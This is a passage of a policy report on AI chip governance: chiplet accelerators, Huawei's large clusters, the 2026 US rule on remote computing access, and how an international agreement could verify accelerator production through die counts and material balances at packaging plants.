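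Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* calls the design hypothetical. It reports Wei's estimate of 120 trillion operations per second at about 60 W, or 2 trillion per watt, and compares this with 8.3 trillion per watt for Nvidia's B200. However, the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers, and Wei did not specify a bit length. At 16 bits, the B200 performs about 2.1 trillion per watt. The Chinese design would therefore be about as efficient as the B200 if Wei meant 16 bits, but only about a quarter as efficient if Wei meant 4 bits.

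Even on the favourable reading, it would take more than eight of these chips to match the speed of one H100. The proposed computing centre would need 8.3 million of them, which would draw 500 MW, not counting cooling or networks.

Stacking mainly improves access to memory. Tom's Hardware points to AMD's V-Cache, a cache die bonded to a processor. The link between them carries 2.5 terabytes per second at 0.05 picojoules per bit, which takes only 1 W. AMD already sells V-Cache, so the bonding method works. A similar link between logic and DRAM could speed up decoding, but it would not make 14 nm arithmetic circuits smaller.

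The "Big Chip" project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is closer to working hardware, though its processor is less ambitious. RISC-V International's *China researchers report 256 core, chiplet-based processor* (2024) describes an early version, called Zhejiang, which has 16 chiplets made at 22 nm, each with 16 cores. The researchers say the design could grow to 100 chiplets and 1,600 cores. The South China Morning Post reports that they also think it could help train AI.

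Both the larger version and the use in AI training are projections. If each core did one 64-bit multiply-accumulate per cycle at a billion cycles per second, 1,600 cores would have a TPP of about 200. Wider arithmetic units would raise that figure, but the project has so far focused on connecting many general-purpose cores rather than building a fast accelerator.

Fudan University researchers have also tested an AI chip that combines several chiplets and does some of its computing inside the memory. They made it at 65 nm and 28 nm, according to JW Insights, and presented it in 2022. Like the Zhejiang work, it is evidence that planar chiplets can work together, but not that they can compete with a current accelerator.

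### Joining packages across racks

Even on CSET's broad reading, the US chip limits apply to nothing larger than a circuit board, so an operator can buy many compliant chips and connect them across a rack or a whole building. The main technical drawback is slower communication between chips. The table gives bandwidth in terabytes per second, counting both directions.

| Connection | Example | Bandwidth |
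|---|---|---|
| Between two dies in a package | Nvidia Blackwell | 10 |
| From one package to others in a rack | Nvidia Blackwell | 1.8 |
| From one package to others across racks | Huawei Atlas 950 | 1.68 |
| From one package to others across racks | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | about 0.7 |
| From one package to other servers, ordinary network | Nvidia H800 cluster | 0.1 |

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the H800 cluster that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to run its models. Patel and colleagues estimate that the CloudMatrix system has 14 optical transceivers per chip. Each link needs a transceiver at both ends, so a chip would have seven links of 400 gigabits per second.

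The CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C accelerators, spread over 12 racks, through switches in another four racks. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server. The extra delay is under a millionth of a second. Software can therefore treat the 16 racks almost as one machine.

The next table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 Blackwell packages, and with Huawei's newer Atlas 950. Speeds are in thousands of trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

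| System | Chips | TPP per chip | Speed | Power, kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 40,000 | 180 | 145 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 12,500 | 300 | 559 |
| Atlas 950 | 1,024 | 7,800 | 498 | about 1,600, without switch cabinets |

The power figures for the first two come from Shilov, in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. By these figures, the CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much power as the Nvidia rack for the same peak speed. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5 and argue that the extra power use matters less in China, which has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips.

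The comparison makes Huawei look better in one respect, because it leaves out 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's rack supports and the 910C does not. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives the rack's 4-bit speed as 1,440 quadrillion operations per second. Without the shortcut for zeros, the figure is half that.

Peak speed matters little if the chips spend most of their time waiting for one another. Zuo and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter language model. In decoding, each 910C produced 1,943 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, slightly more than the 1,850 DeepSeek has reported for each H800. The two tests used different prompts and number formats, so the chips may not be equally fast. Output fell to 538 tokens per second when the researchers required each user's next token within 15 milliseconds instead of 50. Still,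 the result is good evidence that a model can run efficiently across many racks of weaker chips, though it does not cover training.

Networks of this size are expensive. The CloudMatrix needs 6,912 optical transceivers. Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production because, according to Patel and colleagues, it was too costly, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei has a stronger reason to accept these drawbacks. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, told Yicai Global that only large clusters could overcome the limits of China's chip manufacturing (*Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*, 2026).

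The Atlas 950 takes this approach further. Its chips have a lower TPP than the 910C, but the links between them are more than twice as fast. Huawei lists 64 chips and about 100 kW per cabinet. Six cabinets, with 384 chips, would slightly exceed the GB200 NVL72's 16-bit speed at about four times its power. The power ratio would be lower if 100 kW is the cabinets' maximum draw rather than their normal draw.

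In September 2025, Huawei presented the Atlas 950 as a system of 8,192 chips and promised an Atlas 960 with 15,488, according to TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). Zhang, Li and Zheng (2026) report in *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* that the version Huawei was due to show in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, and Huawei's product page also lists 1,024 as the maximum. The full 8,192-chip system would have 128 compute cabinets and 32 communication cabinets, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. At 100 kW each, the compute cabinets alone would draw 12.8 MW.

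None of Huawei's chips in these systems has a TPP below the main US limit of 4,800, but the systems give an idea of what an operator could do with chips that do. Matching the peak performance of one GB200 NVL72 would take about 1,800 chips with a TPP just under 1,600. That is more than the Atlas 950 connects today and less than a quarter of the number Huawei has announced.

Joining weak chips adds no computing power to the total supply. The CloudMatrix contains 768 large compute dies, while the Nvidia rack has 144. A government limit on the total number of dies or their combined performance would therefore still constrain such a system, but a limit on each package would not if every package complied.

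### Adding up a whole data centre

The November 2026 rule limits combined performance, but only for certain customers. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not import.

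Exporters now need a licence if they know that restricted chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s (each with a TPP of about 15,830), 300 B200s at their highest rated speed, or just over four GB200 NVL72 racks. This is a small cluster by current standards. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million.

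The arithmetic is easy once someone knows which chips are in a data centre, but finding out who uses them is harder. The operator must trace each customer's ultimate parent, including customers who rent through an intermediary, and work out how much capacity each one receives. A data centre with 10,000 H100s stays under the threshold if it provides only 700 to Chinese companies. The wording uses the plural "companies", which suggests that two Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would count together.

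The operator must also know which sites to combine. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up performance across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one such system between two buildings. A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, none of which would necessarily know about the other rentals.

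The answers can change after the chips arrive. If a data centre later begins to provide more than the threshold to these customers, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days to get one. A packaging plant's records could help establish how many chips an operator received, but they would not include a new rental contract.

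The rule also leaves a gap for small chips, because the licence requirement applies only to items that BIS already restricts under 3A090, 4A090 and related categories. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each with a TPP just under 1,600, would have a total TPP of nearly 16 million. Its operator could rent all of them to a Chinese company without a licence under this provision, because none of the chips would fall in those categories.

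## How could an international agreement count accelerators made of chiplets?

An international agreement could count finished packages by their performance, then compare the result with the dies and memory that went into them. It could do this because member governments can open foundries, memory makers, packaging plants and data centres to inspectors.

### Five things to count

| Unit | Who counts | Effect of splitting a processor | Other products in the count | What companies must disclose |
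|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies above a threshold | Foundry | Can bring every die below the threshold | Large laptop and graphics chips | Die size and process, sometimes the design |
| All advanced logic, by number of dies or area | Foundry | More dies, but little change in their total area | Phone, computer and network chips | Every customer's orders |
| Finished packages, by performance | Packaging company | None within one package | Some gaming and scientific processors | Contents and speed of each product |
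| Stacks of high-bandwidth memory | Memory makers and packaging companies | None within one package | A few server processors | Deliveries to each customer |
| Installed computing power | Data centre operators | None | Civilian data centres with accelerators | Sites, equipment and owners |

A threshold on single dies would miss the compute dies in AMD's MI300X unless it was low enough to bring in phone processors too.

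If an agreement counted all advanced logic, chip designers would have no threshold to stay under, but the count would have to cover a very large number of wafers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that foundries worldwide completed about 3.8 million wafers at 5 nm and 3 nm in 2025. The four leading US designers of AI chips used about 10% of them, and Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. A 1% error in the total would be 38,000 wafers, roughly as many as TSMC would have needed to make the 3 million dies in the highest estimate of Huawei's supply.

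The incentive to split a chip also depends on whether inspectors count wafers or working dies. Because small dies waste less silicon, a country with a fixed allowance of wafers could produce up to 70% more units of an 800 mm² product by splitting it into nine dies, though the gain is smaller if the maker can switch off faulty parts of a large die. A limit on the total area of working dies would slightly discourage splitting, because the links between dies take up space.

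Splitting a processor within one package does not change the package's score, but a designer could spread the processor over several packages to lower the score of each, unless inspectors also add up scores across packages. That sum needs a minimum score for a processor to be counted, or a list of exempt products. Apple's M4 has a TPP of about 300 from its neural engine alone, so 100 million processors like it would count as much as 1.9 million H100s, though they would be scattered among millions of owners.

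High-bandwidth memory is much more specific to AI. The four US designers accounted for about 90% of the market by value in 2025. But counting stacks gives only a rough measure of a product. Nvidia's B200 and the later B300 both have eight stacks, but the B200 has 192 GB in total and the B300 has 288 GB. Inspectors would also have to record the capacity and generation of each stack.

The clearest proposal for counting installed computing power comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring of any group of AI chips with more than 16 times the computing power or memory of an H100. Chips count as a group if they share a site or a fast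 network, or are networked to work together.

The performance limit is a total TPP of about 253,000. It takes 13 MI300Xs to exceed it, or 159 chips with a TPP just under 1,600, so using small chips doesn't avoid the limit. The memory limit is 1,280 GB, which seven MI300Xs exceed.

The difficulty with this unit is finding the machines. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

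Performance per package is the best main unit for counting new accelerators, because it is close to what governments want to limit and inspectors can apply it before the product is sold. But a packaging plant could leave some packages out of its reports, or send dies to another plant that reports nothing, so inspectors also need to know what happened to every die.

### A material balance at one packaging plant

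A material balance compares what enters a plant with what leaves it or stays there:

missing dies = opening stock + dies received − dies in shipped packages − verified scrap − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts and ends the month with no stock. It receives 10,000 compute dies and ships 1,150 packages with eight dies each. Those packages contain 9,200 dies, which leaves 800. If inspectors find 400 of them in the scrap, the other 400 are missing, enough to build 50 more accelerators. If the accelerators were MI300Xs, they would have the computing power of 66 H100s, about four times MIRI's limit for an unmonitored group.

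Fifty packaging failures would account for the 400 dies in the scrap, because the plant usually loses all eight compute dies when a package fails. That many failures would mean a packaging yield of 95.8%, within the 95–99% that Epoch AI assumes for the mature form of TSMC's CoWoS process.

But the plant itself reports how many packages failed. The table shows how the result changes with the reported number if inspectors accept it without seeing the scrap.

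| Reported packaging yield | Failed packages | Dies in failed packages | Dies missing | Accelerators they could make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12 | 96 | 704 | 88 |
| 95.8% | 50 | 400 | 400 | 50 |
| 95% | 61 | 488 | 312 | 39 |
| 92% | 100 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

A plant that lost 50 packages and diverted 400 dies could hide the diversion by reporting 100 failed packages. The reported yield would look poor for a mature process but believable for a new one. Epoch AI assumes lower yields for the newer version of CoWoS used in Blackwell, especially at first.

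Imperfect testing makes high scrap figures more believable. If one in 180 of the dies that pass the foundry's test is bad, the plant receives about 56 bad dies among the 10,000. Each could ruin a different package, wasting 448 dies in total. Some rejected packages may still be useful. One with a faulty memory stack or two dead compute dies would fail AMD's specification for an MI300X but could do a lot of arithmetic.

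Real plants also always have dies on the production line. Epoch AI assumes that a GPU spends about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing. If 10,000 dies are a month's supply, about 18,000 are on the line at any time, and an error of just over 2% in counting them would be as large as the 400-die gap. The designer may also keep dies in a warehouse or at another packaging company, as Huawei probably did with its TSMC-made dies. Unless inspectors count all these stocks when the agreement begins, members could later supply hidden plants with dies that were never recorded.

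Repeating the balance every month helps distinguish diversion from random errors. If honest mistakes are typically about 200 dies a month in either direction, they partly cancel over a year and leave a typical total error of about 700, while a plant that diverts 400 dies every month will be missing 4,800. Repetition does not help if the plant hides the diversion by overstating its scrap each month, because the balance then shows no gap.

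### Finding out what happened to the missing dies

Inspectors can also count memory stacks. Suppose each package in the example also needs eight. A plant that assembled 1,200 packages, of which 50 failed, used 9,600 stacks. If it reports 100 failures, it is claiming to have assembled 1,250 packages, which would have taken 10,000 stacks. The claim is false if the memory makers tell inspectors they delivered only 9,600.

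This check is weaker if the plant's operator says the missing dies were damaged before assembly, since those dies would not have used any memory. Someone diverting dies could also send them bare to a second plant with its own supply of memory. Inspectors would have to track both dies and memory through every plant, including memory removed from finished packages.

Inspectors could use serial numbers to identify which dies are missing. The foundry could list the serial numbers of the 10,000 dies it sent, and the packaging company could record which eight went into each package. If one of the missing 400 later turned up in a data centre, inspectors could trace it to the plant that lost it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences that are hard to copy, but notes that the method needs more research.

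Inspectors can check random samples instead of every item. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the location and owner of randomly sampled AI chips from manufacture to destruction. Random sampling could also work for scrapped dies. If a plant kept 40 of 800 scrapped dies, enough to build only five accelerators, and replaced them with worthless silicon, inspectors who examined 60 of the 800 at random would find at least one fake about 95% of the time.

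Sampling is useful only if nobody diverts the scrap. Inspectors could put failed packages and dies in sealed containers, count them, and watch the plant destroy them. Ansari argues that governance hardware needs to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible, as with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. That standard is also reasonable for the scrap containers.

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives plants a reason to cooperate. It would treat broken and surplus AI chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and would ban reusing their parts without permission. If the same rule covered dies, the 400 missing dies would count as 50 accelerators until the plant could show otherwise.

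Inspectors would have to keep track of dies and wafers inside the plant, because dies are too small and light for checks at the factory gate to be enough. Scher and colleagues cite a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty as a precedent for monitoring production. The treaty let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. But 400 dies the size of those in the MI300X would weigh about 80 grams, and a single wafer has room for more than 500.

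### What published proposals cover

Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include some tracking of chip production, three include foundry inspections, and two limit how many chips members may make. The proposals give much less detail on when a piece of silicon becomes a chip.

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, covers the most stages. Monitoring would begin when factories make the logic and high-bandwidth memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips are in a declared data centre. Any plant that cannot be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28 nm or more advanced processes, so it would cover some of the planar dies that the US transistor count leaves out.

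But the draft has no rule for dies that will later share a package. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as integrated circuits designed primarily for AI and leave the precise definition to an annex. They expect inspectors to recognise current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised multipliers. The MI300X's compute die has the multipliers, but the memory controllers are on other dies. If a foundry classified such a compute die as an ordinary advanced chip, the draft would let the die move freely between member countries. The annex could prevent this by requiring inspectors to track every advanced logic die until they know which package it is in.

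The draft is also unclear about whether bare compute dies count as AI chips. If they do, 98 MI300X compute dies in one warehouse would exceed the limit for an unmonitored group. If only finished packages count, an owner could store thousands of dies there without having to declare any.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the US export-control definition of an AI chip. That definition specifies how to score a finished package but not a bare die, although the proposal would track chips from the foundry onward.

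Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips. They describe inspections, cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers for tracking the chips, but no method for counting dies before packaging. Their approach would work well for a finished MI300X. To extend it back to the foundry, inspectors would need a record linking each die to its package.

Ansari assesses 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. It rates physical inspection as possible now and a chip registry as possible in the near term. It points out that export controls cannot by themselves stop buyers from combining weaker chips. This point is about finished chips, and none of the 20 descriptions covers joining dies in a package.

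*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspectors could limit a foundry to a maximum number of chips or to a list of authorised designs. The list is more promising for chiplets. A maximum number leaves open whether the MI300X's eight compute dies count as eight chips or as part of one, but an authorised design could specify which packages a die may go into and how many of those dies each package needs. The packaging plant could then check its work against the same document.

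### What inspection rights change

One state's export controls only determine whether a particular item may go to a particular customer. BIS can require site visits when a foreign designer wants approved status, but it has no similar leverage over a Chinese plant that packages Chinese dies. Accelerators that a country makes for its own use also fall outside these controls because they are not exports.

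Under an agreement, a government would accept inspections of plants on its territory, including plants that do not need American technology or customers. Inspectors could compare a foundry's shipments with a packaging company's receipts in another country. They could also record small dies without immediately deciding whether to restrict them, because production records are useful even for permitted products.

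If Chinese plants admitted inspectors acting for the United States, American plants would have to admit inspectors acting for China. Under MIRI's draft, the two countries would initially share control, and each would have a veto. But most of the relevant plants are in Taiwan, whose status China disputes. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

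Rival governments would also have to agree on what a discrepancy means, since 400 missing dies could be the result of theft, bad bookkeeping or deliberate diversion. BIS, by contrast, can refuse a licence on suspicion. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the country switch off some of its AI data centres while they investigate. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a country cannot build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

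### Secrecy, cost and accelerators outside the count

Companies would object most strongly to disclosing their yields. A competitor could use them to estimate a plant's costs and how well the company had mastered a new process, and customers could use them to bargain over prices. A material balance necessarily reveals yields, because anyone who knows how many dies entered, shipped and failed can calculate them.

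The figures do not have to reach competitors or even foreign governments, though. Baker and colleagues describe computers that both sides have checked, which take in confidential data and release only a short result, such as pass or fail. They mainly have AI models in mind, but think such tools could also protect declarations about who owns chips. Adding up dies should be much easier. Inspectors who examine scrap would still see something of the product, so companies would want to escort them and limit what they could take away.

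The cost of routine checks looks manageable. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Far fewer foundries and packaging plants matter for AI chips. Packaging companies also already need detailed production records to find the causes of defects.

Resolving a discrepancy could be much more expensive. When the IAEA cannot explain a result, it may have to count a nuclear plant's whole inventory again, which Baker and colleagues describe as slow and costly. A packaging plant with 18,000 dies on the line could have to stop production for a recount. Die-level serial numbers would reduce the need for full recounts, because inspectors could search for particular dies instead.

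Production outside the agreement is harder to deal with. MIRI's draft would normally bar members from selling AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-members, and would require permission for sales of other advanced chips. A non-member without its own foundries would therefore have few dies to package. But a country with a complete supply chain, which China is trying to build, could produce accelerators that were never counted. The agreement depends on such countries joining, because better accounting at TSMC would not cover chips made elsewhere.

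Designs without high-bandwidth memory would escape the memory tally even inside member countries. Nvidia's L20, made for China, uses ordinary graphics memory, and Wei Shaojun's plan for 14 nm accelerators would bond logic directly to DRAM. These products would still appear in a count of packages by performance, as long as the count did not define an accelerator by its memory. MIRI's draft avoids that problem for installed chips because its memory limit covers all accelerator memory and its performance limit applies separately. Inspectors could ask packaging plants for a record of every memory die attached to a logic die. Delivery records from makers of ordinary DRAM would be of little help in counting accelerators, because ordinary DRAM has so many other buyers.
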